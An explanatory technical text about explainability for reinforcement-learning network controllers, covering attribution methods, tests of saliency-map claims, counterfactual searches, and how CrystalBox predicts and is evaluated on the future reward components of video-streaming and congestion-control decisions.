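Patel and colleagues tried LIME on both kinds of contrastive question, the one about two actions and the one about two similar states. They picked two moments in a video stream when the buffer had stayed constant and the sizes and download times of recent chunks had fluctuated in much the same way. Yet the controller chose medium quality in one state and high quality in the other. They ran LIME for both actions in both states and then compared the return components.

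| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's choice | Medium quality | High quality |
| LIME's top inputs for medium quality | Recent chunk sizes, download times, buffer | The same |
| LIME's top inputs for high quality | The same | The same |
| Expected stalling with high quality | Enough to make medium the better choice | No such penalty |

LIME's lists don't help with either question, because the same inputs come first in all four cases. The return components show that medium quality has the higher expected return in state 1 because it leads to less stalling. In state 2, high quality no longer leads to more stalling, so its sharper picture gives it the higher expected return.

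This is a single pair of states, which the researchers chose to motivate their own method. They tested only LIME on it. They hypothesise that other attribution methods, such as SARFA and Shapley values, would fail in the same way because they also use only the inputs. The comparison is also based on which inputs rank highest, but two LIME explanations that name the same inputs can still differ in the signs and sizes of their coefficients.

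There is also reason to doubt the strongest form of the hypothesis. A controller's probabilities depend only on its inputs, so some difference between the two states must account for the different choices. Shapley values could find that difference if the calculation started with state 1's inputs and replaced them one by one with state 2's. The scores would then add up to the whole change in the probability of choosing high quality. They might show, for instance, that a slightly shorter last download was responsible, but the operator would still have to work out that it mattered because of stalling.

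### Why the policy alone does not reveal consequences

Attribution scores for a policy's output cannot, even in principle, determine the consequences of a rejected action B on their own. The scores depend only on the policy π, the state s and any reference data the method uses to fill in missing inputs. The return component Q_c^π(s, B) also depends on how the environment responds to B and on the reward. If the environment or the reward changes while the policy stays fixed, the consequences of B can change, but the policy still gives the same output for every input. Its gradients, its blur scores and its LIME coefficients for the same altered copies of the input therefore stay the same.

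The streaming example with 5 seconds in the buffer illustrates this. Suppose the controller stays at 1850 kbps. If the fast trace has a probability of 90 per cent, staying has an expected return of 3.68 over two chunks, and stepping up to 2850 kbps has an expected return of 3.39. If the probability is 95 per cent, stepping up has an expected return of 4.03, so staying is a mistake. Stepping up is also better at 90 per cent if the reward's weight on stalling is reduced from 4.3 to 3, which raises the expected return of stepping up to 3.78. An attribution for the same network in the same state would be identical in all three cases.

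For missing inputs, SVERL averages over the states that the controller visits when it runs. Worse network conditions lead the controller to different states, so the scores for behaviour can change even if the policy doesn't. But the scores stay exactly the same if the policy is fixed and a change doesn't affect which states the controller visits. A new reward doesn't affect this, and neither does a change in what would follow from stepping up in a state where the controller never steps up. Either change may still alter the return of the rejected action by any amount.

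The argument does not apply in the same way to attributions for a critic or a Q-network, because these networks learn about the environment and the rewards during training and output estimates of returns. The limit also does not apply to SVERL's outcome scores, because calculating them requires the environment.

### Dividing the gap between two actions among the inputs

A Q-network even allows attributions that are contrastive in the strict sense. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, calculate Shapley values for the gap between the best action a* and an alternative a:

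ΔQ(s, a*, a) = Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a)

The method assigns each input a share of the gap, and a second version averages the gap over all actions. The researchers tested the method in small environments such as grid worlds and the taxi simulation. They restricted it to fully trained policies because a partly trained one may not estimate returns accurately.

Shi and colleagues argue that SVERL cannot explain why a controller prefers one action to another. That seems too strong, because the Shapley values of a difference equal the difference of the Shapley values. An engineer can calculate Shapley values separately for Q(s, a*) and Q(s, a), filling in missing inputs the same way for both, and then subtract to find how much each input contributes to the preference for a* over a.

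The result resembles a reward difference explanation, but it divides the gap among inputs instead of return components. In the invented example in which medium quality beat high quality by 0.8, the return components contributed −0.8 for quality, +0.3 for fewer changes and +1.3 for stalling. A division by input might give +0.6 for the low buffer, +0.3 for recent throughput and −0.1 for the last bitrate. Both lists add up to 0.8, and both explain why medium beat high. An operator needs the list of inputs to investigate a suspected buffer sensor fault, and the return components to find out what viewers would have experienced at high quality. One can also combine the two by dividing the stalling difference among the inputs.

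### What would have changed the choice?

Counterfactual states show how far an input would have to change before the controller chose a different action, which attribution scores do not. Return components cannot show this either, because they describe what follows from each action in the present state. The search for a counterfactual state can use the controller itself instead of a simplified copy.

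STACHE does this for controllers that always take the same action in the same state, when each state is a list of discrete values. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences between their numerical values, plus one for each category that differs. Starting from the state under study, the algorithm visits all states one step away and computes the controller's action in each. States where the action is unchanged join the *robustness region*, and the search continues from them. States where the action changes lie on the boundary, and the ones closest to the start are the *minimal counterfactuals*.

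Elashkin and Grumberg used the method to follow controllers for the taxi simulation through training. In a state where the taxi should pick up its passenger, the untrained controller drove into a wall, and its robustness region contained nine largely unrelated states. The trained controller picked up the passenger, and its region contained only three states, which differed in the destination. Moving either the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action, as it should. In another state, the taxi only had to drive south. Halfway through training, the controller still drove north there, and the region contained one state. By the end of training, it contained 125. The size of the region is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task, because a small region is right for a pick-up but can indicate an unstable decision in navigation.

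An exhaustive search is impractical for Pensieve, whose inputs are mostly continuous. Such a search also considers states the system could never reach. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* compares four ways of finding counterfactual states in a more realistic setting, a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations and 38 inputs. The controller moves up to ten bikes at a time from one station to another, and demand varies with the weather and the time of day. For 100 selected states, each method found a counterfactual 99 per cent of the time.

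One of the four, GANterfactual-RL, trains a network to turn a state into a similar one with a different action. Training took more than half a day, and the network then produced each state in less than a millisecond. But 18 per cent of its states broke basic rules, for example by putting more bikes at a station than it can hold. The other three are versions of RACCER, which looks for states that the system can reach through a series of actions. All of its states were plausible, but each took between 35 and 191 seconds to find, and the method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. One version searches the past to show an operator what would have had to happen earlier for the controller to act differently now.

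Any change of action counted as a success, because there were too many possible actions to search for a particular one. An answer may therefore explain why the controller moved ten bikes instead of nine, even if the operator wanted to know why it did not send them to another station.

### Testing claims based on saliency maps

People often infer more from attributions than the scores show. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain controllers for Atari games, and found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 of 90 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the controller's behaviour, but only three came with further experiments. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that a controller had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

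Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims. They trained one controller for each of two games and used a version of the games in which they could move objects. If a claim was right, the saliency map should have changed, or stayed the same, in a predictable way when they moved an object.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Controllers often dig a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map highlights it, which suggests that the controller has learned to aim at tunnels. To test this, researchers shifted the whole wall sideways, leaving the tunnel intact. The tunnel's saliency weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The saliency depended on the tunnel's position, so the controller had not learned a general rule about tunnels.

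The second game was Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, perhaps because the controller used the score to guide its route. The researchers changed the score display in four ways and compared the controller's reward and the score's saliency with those in the original game.

| Change to the displayed score | Correlation between the changes in saliency and in reward |
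|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 |
| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.04 |
| Started at 3000 and counted down | 0.12 |

The controller's reward fell by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Someone who saw only the saliency maps would not have noticed that the controller was now playing badly. The table covers a method that masks whole objects, and gradients and blurring gave similarly weak correlations.

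The last claim, which had seemed obvious from watching the game, was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach because the controller has learned to avoid them. But in 1000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.04.

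These experiments refute particular interpretations of the maps for two controllers, and Atrey and colleagues call their choice of model arbitrary. A saliency map shows how strongly an output reacts to part of the screen, and the maps may still have been correct about that, since none of the experiments shows otherwise. In Amidar, changing the score made the controller play worse, so the controller did depend on the score display, as the map had suggested and few people would have guessed.

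Checking the maps themselves is harder because nobody knows how the networks reach their decisions. Saulières describes a test that randomises the network's parameters. If a map stays much the same afterwards, it cannot depend on what the network has learned. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps in only one case, where they had put the decisive feature on the screen themselves. Maier and colleagues have rebuilt the Atari console so that researchers can check gradients against its known inner workings, but this does not provide a correct answer for a network that plays on it.

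Atrey and colleagues still recommend saliency maps as an exploratory tool for generating hypotheses that other experiments can test. A good hypothesis names the salient objects, what the controller has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that should result. Researchers have also used the maps to follow controllers through training. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier study found that the maps of Atari controllers gradually grew more similar to the gaze of human players, and that this similarity was associated with better play.

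One of the three claims with further experiments is an example of the exploratory use. Saliency maps for Ms. Pac-Man had suggested that a controller was memorising positions instead of reacting to the game, so the researchers placed an extra pellet next to a path the controller had followed in training. The controller went past without eating it. An operator can test a streaming controller in the same way. If the buffer level has the highest score in a state where the controller stayed at 1850 kbps, raising the level from 5 seconds to 12 and running the network again will show whether the low buffer kept the controller from choosing a higher bitrate.

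## How can future returns be predicted for a controller that is already trained?

An operator can run the network again with a fuller buffer to check whether the low buffer kept the controller at 1850 kbps, but this does not show what would have happened at 2850 kbps. To estimate that, the operator needs the return components of the rejected action, which are averages over possible futures.

A simulator cannot calculate those futures during a live stream because the coming bandwidth has not been recorded yet. Without a good model of P_z, the external process that determines bandwidth, an explainer cannot extend the trace and plan ahead as a chess program does.

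### What earlier explainers of outcomes needed

The most direct approach is to simulate both alternatives. Van der Waa and colleagues do this with a transition model T, which gives the probability of each next state. They first turn the user's question into a second policy by changing the controller's Q-values:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t holds the values the controller learned. Q_I adds a bonus to the actions the user asked about, and the bonus fades in states further from the present one. The method then simulates the policies with and without the bonus and translates the states they reach into concepts such as "next to a trap". The explanation lists the consequences that occur under one policy but not the other.

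When T is unknown, van der Waa and colleagues suggest learning it with a separate model. For streaming, that model would have to predict bandwidth, which is the original problem. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* adds that small errors in a learned model accumulate from step to step. It also criticises the method for following only the most probable path. In the streaming example, where the fast trace has a probability of 90 per cent, stepping up to 2850 kbps looks better on the most probable path, although staying is better on average over both traces. Van der Waa and colleagues mention following all the paths instead, but this still requires their probabilities.

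Other researchers replace the simulator with a causal model, which describes how actions and variables affect each other. According to Saulières, some define this model by hand and others learn it from the controller's interactions with its environment.

Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, avoid modelling the environment. They explain a robot's actions by the probability that each one leads to success, and estimate this probability in three ways:

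- Keep a record of every training episode. For each state and action, divide the number of times it occurred in a successful episode by the number of times it occurred at all.
- Learn a second table alongside the Q-values, with the update P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α [φ + P(s', a') − P(s, a)]. Here φ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise.
- Convert the Q-value directly, using P ≈ (1 − σ) · (½ log₁₀(Q / R) + 1). R is the reward for success and σ is the degree of randomness in the robot's movements.

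With a Q-value of 0.6, a reward of 1 and no randomness, the third formula gives a probability of 0.89. Cruz and colleagues did not derive this formula but chose its shape to resemble the results of the other two methods. None of the three estimates uses a model of the environment, although Patel and colleagues list this work among the explainers that need an accurate one. The estimates are hard to apply to streaming because the record and the second table have to be built during training, the formula needs Q-values, and a video stream has no moment of success or failure to count.

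Explanation methods also commonly require changes to training. The drQ rule learns return components only while it trains the controller. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) keeps the controller's learning rule but learns a *belief map* alongside it. For each state and action, the map holds the estimated discounted number of times the controller will visit each later state. Whenever training updates a Q-value, it also updates the map, using the same rule and assuming the same next action. If both are stored in tables that start at zero, multiplying the expected visits by the rewards and summing the results gives exactly the Q-value.

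Yau and colleagues also argue that nobody can recover such expectations after training, but their proof only rules out reconstructing them from the values alone. It uses a small maze with two routes, each worth 2 points in total, so a value of 2 at the start is not enough to tell which route the controller expects to take. An engineer who still has the controller and a simulator can run the controller again and record what happens.

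However, the two approaches can give different answers. In one experiment, Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack player on a small, fixed set of past games. Its belief map overstated the risk that another card would take it over 21, which explains why it stopped drawing too early. New simulated games would show the real risk, but not the mistaken expectation behind the player's choice.

### CrystalBox's procedure

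CrystalBox runs the finished controller again and trains a separate network on the results. It needs the controller, a simulator that reports each part of the reward, and the training traces. The procedure has six steps:

1. Replay the training traces in the simulator with the controller's parameters fixed.
2. Collect two kinds of rollout. In 85 per cent of the data, the controller chooses every action. In the rest, the rollout begins with an exploratory action and the controller chooses all the later ones.
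3. For each sampled state and action, add up the discounted rewards of each component over t_max = 5 steps. Later rewards count as zero.
4. After taking a sample, skip the next five steps before taking another, because neighbouring states and returns are very similar.
5. Scale the returns to the range from 0 to 1, since the components can differ by several orders of magnitude.
6. Train a network to predict the component returns from the state and the action.

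The exploratory rollouts make contrastive questions possible. If Pensieve almost never picks 4300 kbps on a slow connection, ordinary rollouts contain almost no examples of what happens when it does. The exploratory action must come first because the Q-value describes one unusual action followed by normal behaviour. For the same reason, Patel and colleagues do not let the exploratory action affect the returns of earlier samples. Otherwise, a stall caused by the forced choice of 4300 kbps would lower the return recorded for the bitrate the controller chose two chunks earlier.

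The predictor takes two inputs: the action and, instead of the raw state, the *embedding* φ(s). The embedding is the list of numbers that the controller's own network computes from the state before it chooses an action. Training has already shaped these numbers to help predict good actions and values. Both inputs pass through a few shared layers, which then divide into one branch, or tail, per component. For streaming, the tails predict quality, change in quality and stalling. Because the action is an input, the same design works for Aurora's continuous sending rates.

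Training the predictor takes two stages. The first adjusts the shared layers and the tails together, and the second freezes the shared layers and fine-tunes the tails at a lower learning rate. Neither stage changes the controller. Patel and colleagues tried layers of 64 to 512 units and found the smaller ones sufficient.

They describe the training objective in two ways. The main text gives an update that reduces the difference between a prediction and its sample, which amounts to minimising the squared error:

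Q_c(φ(s), a) ← Q_c(φ(s), a) + α [ sampled return − Q_c(φ(s), a) ]

According to the appendix, each tail outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution. For a sampled return y, this is (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ, plus a constant. Both objectives are lowest when the prediction equals the average return, but the likelihood objective gives less weight to samples from situations where returns vary widely. σ would also give an operator an estimate of that variation, but the published explanations contain only the expected returns.

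CrystalBox collects rollouts by querying the controller, but it takes the embedding from inside the network, so it needs more than the query access that Patel and colleagues say is enough. If a supplier provides only the controller's outputs, the operator would have to train the predictor on raw states, which may need more data.

### One training target, calculated by hand

Take the familiar state with 5 seconds in the buffer and a last bitrate of 1850 kbps. An exploratory rollout begins with 2850 kbps on the slow trace of 1.9 Mbps. The picture freezes for a second, and the controller then picks lower bitrates. Its later choices are invented, but the rewards follow Pensieve's formula:

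| Step | Bitrate | Quality | Change in quality | Stalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2850 kbps | 2.85 | −1.00 | −4.30 |
| 2 | 1200 kbps | 1.20 | −1.65 | 0 |
| 3 | 1850 kbps | 1.85 | −0.65 | 0 |
| 4 | 1850 kbps | 1.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1850 kbps | 1.85 | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the five steps have weights of 1, 0.99, 0.980, 0.970 and 0.961. The targets before scaling are:

- Quality: 2.85 + 0.99 × 1.20 + (0.980 + 0.970 + 0.961) × 1.85 = 9.42
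- Change in quality: −1.00 − 0.99 × 1.65 − 0.980 × 0.65 = −3.27
- Stalling: −4.30

The drop to 1200 kbps and the return to 1850 kbps incur more than twice the penalty of the original step up. A forecast of only the first chunk would not include these later penalties.

On the fast trace, the same first action gives a different target. If the controller stays at 2850 kbps for all five chunks, the components are 13.97 for quality, −1.00 for changes and 0 for stalling. The predictor receives both targets for the same input, so it cannot match both. If nine rollouts in ten follow the fast trace, the squared error is lowest when the predictor outputs the average, which is 13.51 for quality, −1.23 for changes and −0.43 for stalling. The predictor thus learns the effect of P_z on the returns without predicting bandwidth.

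For the state in which the controller preferred medium to high quality while LIME listed the same inputs for both, the trained predictor gave these components:

| Action | Quality | Change in quality | Stalling | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium quality | 16.65 | −0.87 | −6.3 | 9.477 |
| High quality | 16.84 | −0.84 | −6.7 | 9.371 |

The printed components for high quality add up to 9.30, not 9.371, but medium quality is ahead either way. Its lead is only 1 or 2 per cent of the total, so a small prediction error could reverse it.

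### Why the predictions converge, and to what

Monte Carlo policy evaluation estimates expected returns by averaging the returns of complete rollouts. Each rollout gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the expected return. The average of N independent rollouts approaches the expected return as N grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If the reward is split into components, the same holds for each component.

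The method also avoids the error that produced the phantom gold in Cliffworld, where each component was calculated as if the controller would next take the best action for that component. A Monte Carlo rollout uses the actions the controller actually took. All components come from the same rollout, so they describe the same policy and add up to its return.

Patel and colleagues conclude that the standard proof applies and that CrystalBox converges to the true Q-function. However, CrystalBox cuts the sum off after five steps, so its predictions approach the expected five-step return rather than the full Q-value. The rollouts must also keep covering every state and action that an operator may ask about. If engineers spread the exploratory 15 per cent evenly over Pensieve's five unchosen bitrates, each gets about 3 per cent of the samples, plus any from the controller's own random choices.

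A table with a separate entry for every state and action would then converge to the right averages. A neural network shares its parameters among all states, so it may fit some of them badly. If the embedding has discarded information that affects future stalls but not the choice of bitrate, the predictor can only average over the states that the embedding no longer distinguishes.

Like drQ's components, the averages describe live traffic only if the training traces represent it. Retraining the controller changes its behaviour and its embeddings, so the engineer has to collect new rollouts and train a new predictor.

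A streaming controller chooses its bitrate using only the recorded state and perhaps a random number, so among rollouts that start in the same state, those with a high bitrate face the same mix of future bandwidth conditions as those with a low one. This avoids a bias that can affect comparisons between patients who did and did not receive a drug, because doctors may choose the drug for reasons missing from the data. The exploratory actions do not introduce this bias either, as long as their choice does not depend on the rest of the trace.

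Long rollouts would make the samples much noisier. Patel and colleagues warn that the variance of an unlimited return could be close to infinite, because traces can be of any length. They justify the five-step limit on the grounds that actions take effect quickly in computer systems. For example, when a controller lowers the bitrate of a video, the viewer sees the change in the next chunk. They expect the method to be hard to transfer to games that give a reward only at the end, since a single final score reveals little about any one earlier move.

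### Sampling a future when the question arises

Without a trained predictor, an operator could still guess how the trace will continue. Patel and colleagues built two such methods for comparison. The simpler one, naive sampling, works as follows:

1. Pick a training trace and a starting time at random.
2. Start the simulator in the present state, take the action in question, and follow the controller for five steps on that stretch of the trace.
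3. Repeat with other traces and average the component returns.

The random choice does not use the information about the connection in the state. This matters because the traces are very unbalanced. The streaming traces come from several months of logs from Puffer, a public live-streaming platform. Most have an average throughput well above the highest bitrate, and only a few have low or strongly varying throughput. Patel and colleagues cite a similar finding by Google that more than 93 per cent of YouTube streams never stall.

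Suppose that 93 per cent of the training traces are fast and 7 per cent are slow, as in the example with 5 seconds in the buffer. Suppose also that the last few chunks have arrived at 1.9 Mbps, and that the connection stays slow in 80 per cent of such cases. Stepping up to 2850 kbps then has an expected stalling penalty of 0.80 × 4.3 = 3.44 on the first chunk. Naive sampling gives 0.07 × 4.3 = 0.30, which makes stepping up look almost safe.

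Distribution-aware sampling is designed to reduce this error. It groups the training traces into clusters, compares the network conditions in the current state with each cluster, and draws a trace from the closest one. This approximates the probability of the next input given the state. In the invented case, a cluster of only slow traces would give a penalty of 4.30. That is much closer to 3.44 than 0.30 is, but it leaves out the chance that the connection recovers.

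In the published tests, clustering improved the predictions considerably, especially for streaming, but CrystalBox had smaller errors than both sampling methods. The tests used a streaming controller that had run on Puffer and, for congestion control, Aurora's controller. Aurora's traces were synthetic, generated from ranges of throughput, latency, queue size and loss, and were less unbalanced than the streaming traces.

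CrystalBox handles the imbalance better because each of its training samples pairs a state with the future that actually followed it on the same trace. States with low recent throughput are therefore mostly paired with low-throughput futures, and nobody has to define clusters. But the predictor still learns from the same unbalanced collection, which contains few examples of the conditions in which stalls occur.

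*Plume* (2023) addresses the imbalance when training controllers. It identifies the features that matter most in the traces, sorts the traces into clusters, and prioritizes the important clusters. Using the same selection for the explainer would supply more examples of stalls. But it could also make the explanations too pessimistic, because a state that fits both fast and slow traces would appear more often with slow ones. The engineer would have to weight the samples to restore the original proportions.

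### Latency and joint training

Sampling also needs a simulator every time someone asks a question, whereas CrystalBox needs one only to collect its training data. In the tests, CrystalBox produced an explanation in less than 10 milliseconds, while the sampling methods took 50 to 250. CrystalBox saves time by reusing the embedding that the controller has already calculated.

Whether the difference matters depends on the system. A player that downloads a four-second chunk can usually wait a quarter of a second, and an engineer who studies yesterday's logs can wait much longer, but congestion controllers act at much shorter intervals. Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska point out in *Towards Future-Based Explanations for Deep RL Network Controllers* that the explainer can run in parallel without delaying the controller's decisions, because the explainer's forecasts reach beyond the next step.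 Speed then matters mainly for warnings, which have to arrive before the stall they predict.

The same paper asks that explainers stay separate from the controller, so that they don't reduce its performance. Patel and colleagues tested this in congestion control by training a controller and an explainer together, with shared parameters. They had expected that the two might help each other, since a network that predicts throughput, latency and loss might also choose better sending rates. Training minimised a weighted sum:

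loss = controller's loss + w × explainer's loss

They tried values of w from 0.01 to 0.5. Increasing w made the controller perform worse, and no value made the explainer as accurate as separate training did. A likely reason is that the controller keeps changing during joint training, so returns collected early on come from a policy that no longer exists. The shared parameters also have to serve both the controller and the explainer.

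The experiment covers only one environment and one way of sharing parameters, so it doesn't show that every explainer learned during training is harmful. For example, the belief maps of Yau and colleagues are learned alongside the Q-values without affecting them. But an operator who receives a finished controller can't use either kind of joint learning, so for that operator the result mainly shows that going without it didn't reduce accuracy.

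### Learning from single steps and from records

*Temporal Policy Decomposition*, the 2025 method that splits return components by time step, offers another way to explain a finished controller. It also learns without a model of the environment, but it does not need complete rollouts. For each component it learns a series of estimates, where Q_{c,h} covers the next h steps and Q_{c,0} is zero:

Q_{c,h}(s, a) ← Q_{c,h}(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_{c,h−1}(s', a') − Q_{c,h}(s, a) ]

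The next action a' comes from the controller under study. The one-step estimate is trained to predict the immediate reward, the two-step estimate to predict the immediate reward plus the one-step estimate for the next state, and so on. With h = 5, the target is the same five-step return that CrystalBox predicts. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* proves that the estimates converge when they are stored in a table, under weaker conditions than an earlier proof required.

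Each update uses only one recorded step, and another controller may have chosen that step's action. In principle, an operator could therefore learn the components from logs of live traffic, without a simulator, if the logs contain the rejected actions often enough. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) already turns historical data into written rules that describe a trained policy, such as one that recommends antenna tilts, but it leaves contrastive explanations to future work.

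Learning from single steps has a drawback in input-driven environments. The update relies on the next state s' containing everything relevant to the future. Suppose two viewers reach the same recorded state, one on a stable home connection and the other on a train about to enter a tunnel. The update gives both the same average future, even if the earlier state had distinguished them. A complete rollout keeps each viewer's own trace to the end. Pensieve's record of the last eight chunks reduces the problem because it usually shows what kind of connection the viewer has, but it cannot show that a tunnel is ahead.

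## How accurate are return-based explanations, and accurate about what?

A forecast of future returns can be checked against the returns that follow. Patel and colleagues define the fidelity of CrystalBox's predictions in this way, separately for each return component c:

FD_c = ‖ Q_c^π(s, a) − Pred(Q_c^π(s, a)) ‖

Q_c^π(s, a) is the true component, and Pred(Q_c^π(s, a)) is the predicted one. Despite its name, this fidelity measure is an error, so a perfect predictor would score zero.

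### Measuring an error without the true value

Nobody can calculate the true component for a controller on the internet, because it is an average over all the ways the bandwidth might change in the future. Patel and colleagues therefore compare predictions with sampled returns. They collect these returns on traces held out of the predictor's training, using the same method as for the training samples.

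A sampled return y reflects the luck of one trace. For a prediction p, the expected squared error has two parts:

E[(y − p)²] = (Q_c − p)² + Var(y)

Only the first part measures how far the prediction is from the true component. The second part gives even a perfect predictor a positive error, but it is the same for every method tested on the same cases, so the method with the lowest average error is still the best predictor.

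In the streaming example, the stalling penalty for raising the bitrate to 2850 kbps is 4.30 points on the slow trace and zero on the fast one. If nine traces in ten are fast, the true stalling component is −0.43.

| Prediction | Squared error, fast trace | Squared error, slow trace | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.43 (correct) | 0.18 | 14.98 | 1.66 |
| 0 (never stalls) | 0 | 18.49 | 1.85 |

The correct prediction has an average error only 10 per cent lower than that of the predictor that ignores stalls. The predictor that ignores stalls has the smaller error in nine cases out of ten, so it also has the lower median error. Patel and colleagues publish their results as distributions of squared errors, and for stalling the upper end matters more than the middle. An engineer could also check calibration by collecting all the held-out cases with a prediction near −0.43 and seeing whether their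 returns average about −0.43.

### Results for streaming and congestion control

Patel and colleagues tested CrystalBox on Aurora and on maguro, which they describe as the best streaming controller on the Puffer platform. In each environment, CrystalBox predicted all three return components with lower error than naive and distribution-aware sampling, for both factual and counterfactual actions. The counterfactual result matters more for contrastive questions, because an operator can check a forecast for the factual action by waiting.

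The main streaming results cover only traces where stalls and drops in quality could occur. When the researchers included all traces, the gap between the methods shrank, but their ranking stayed the same. On a fast connection, the best policy is always to send the highest bitrate, so the returns are easy to predict.

Patel and colleagues attribute CrystalBox's advantage to estimates that are "unbiased by construction", unlike those from sampling. Its training samples are unbiased, but the network's predictions may not be. The comparison shows that CrystalBox predicts returns better than two sampling methods do, for one controller in each environment. Its predictions may still be too inaccurate to rank two actions whose returns differ by 1 or 2 per cent, as in the researchers' example of medium and high quality.

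Ranking two actions depends on the error in the difference between their predictions, whereas FD_c scores each prediction separately. If the predictor overestimates stalling equally for both actions, the errors cancel, but if it errs in opposite directions, they add up. An engineer could test the difference by replaying the same held-out trace twice from the same state, once with each action. Both runs would have the same bandwidth, so any chance effects that are equal for both actions would cancel out.

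### Errors that held-out traces cannot reveal

Held-out traces come from the same recordings as the training traces and share their flaws. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) measured one such flaw on Puffer. The throughput in a recording depends partly on the bitrates the algorithm chose at the time, as Pensieve's designers had also noticed. Puffer assigns viewers to algorithms at random, so each algorithm should face the same network conditions on average. The researchers could therefore leave out one algorithm's data, simulate that algorithm on the other algorithms' traces, and compare the simulated results with those of its real viewers.

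An ordinary replay simulator mispredicted the share of time spent stalling by 49 to 68 per cent. CausalSim, which first infers the underlying network conditions, was off by at most 28 per cent. In one case, the ordinary simulator predicted that a retuned algorithm would stall more than a standard one (1.34 times as much), but with real viewers it stalled less (0.7 times as much).

CrystalBox's streaming traces also come from Puffer, so it predicts the return of a counterfactual bitrate using throughput that Puffer may have recorded at another bitrate. The held-out returns have the same problem, so FD_c can be low even when the predictions are wrong for real viewers. The bias may be smaller over five chunks than over the whole streams that Alomar and colleagues simulated.

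### Forecasts, the controller's own estimates, and causes

FD_c measures how accurately an explanation predicts what will happen if the controller takes an action and then continues as usual. An operator may also want to know what the controller estimates, or what caused its choice. In Cliffworld, the HRA controller's estimates caused its choice. It walked into the wall because they included gold that wasn't there, which a correct forecast would have left out.

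Maguro, like Pensieve, picks bitrates with a network that outputs no estimated return. According to *Plume*, its value network runs only in training.

Researchers can look for expectations inside such a network with *probes*, simple classifiers that predict something from its internal activations. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) applied them to a controller for a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. One probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. The researchers then used the probes to alter the activations and checked whether the controller's action changed to match. Although most probes predicted well, alterations made with the probe for box movements had a strong effect, those made with the probe for the player's movements had a mild effect, and those made with most of the others had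 little effect.

CrystalBox's predictor resembles a probe because it takes the controller's embedding as input. If the predictor correctly forecasts a stall, the embedding contains information about stalls, but the controller may have lowered the bitrate for another reason. To show that expected stalling was the cause, an engineer would have to alter the stall information in the embedding and see whether the bitrate changed.

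Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a similar Sokoban controller. They used probes to find planned routes in its activations. Probes given only the board predicted the routes much less well, which suggests that the controller had worked out the routes itself. By altering the activations, the researchers could make it form and carry out a different plan. However, Sokoban has no randomness and the controller receives the whole board as input, whereas a streaming controller's activations cannot contain the future bandwidth.

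### Can anyone recover what a controller expected?

Yau and colleagues want to know the controller's implicit estimate of how likely it is to reach each later state. Their theorem states that no post-hoc method can provide this in any environment with more than one optimal policy. The proof uses the maze with two equally good routes, which works as follows:

1. The controller starts at s₀. Moving up leads to s₁ and moving down leads to s₂, with no reward for either move.
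2. From s₁, moving up earns 2 points and moving down earns 1. From s₂, moving up earns 1 point and moving down earns 2. The episode then ends.
3. Without discounting, both first moves have a Q-value of 2. One optimal route goes up twice and the other goes down twice.
4. A Q-learning controller that breaks ties arbitrarily may take either route. The value of s₀ is 2 in both cases, so it does not reveal which route the controller expects to take.

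Someone with the whole table of Q-values and a map of the maze, instead of this one value, could work out almost everything the controller will do. For example, they could see from the table that after a first move up, the controller will move up again. They would be unable to work out only how the controller breaks the tie at the start.

A Q-value leaves out more information when the environment is random. An estimate of 3.39 for stepping up to 2850 kbps could mean a sharp picture with occasional stalls or a blurrier one with none. The outcome the controller had learned to expect would depend on its training traces, and a map of the environment would not show which it was.

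One reviewer of the paper by Yau and colleagues noted that a single counterexample shows only that recovery is not always possible, whereas the theorem is that recovery is never possible when several policies are optimal. The same reviewer asked what the method adds beyond simulating the controller, and wanted evidence that expectations differ from reality in realistic settings. Another asked how anyone could verify that the explanations show what the controller intends, and suggested using them to change its behaviour. The meta-reviewer praised the theory but called the mismatch between expectation and reality a major assumption that the paper should have stated earlier.

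The method in question is the belief map, which has this update rule:

H(s, a) ← (1 − α) H(s, a) + α [ 1_{s,a} + γ H(s', a') ]

The belief map H(s, a) holds the expected discounted visits, and 1_{s,a} counts the present one. The proof that the map matches the Q-values is by induction. Both start at zero, so the visits multiplied by their rewards initially add up to the Q-value. Each update then mixes the old estimate, the present step and the next estimate in the same proportions for both, which preserves the equality. The proof requires the reward to depend only on the state and action. It also fails for neural networks because they start from random values, although Yau and colleagues still found the networks' belief maps informative.

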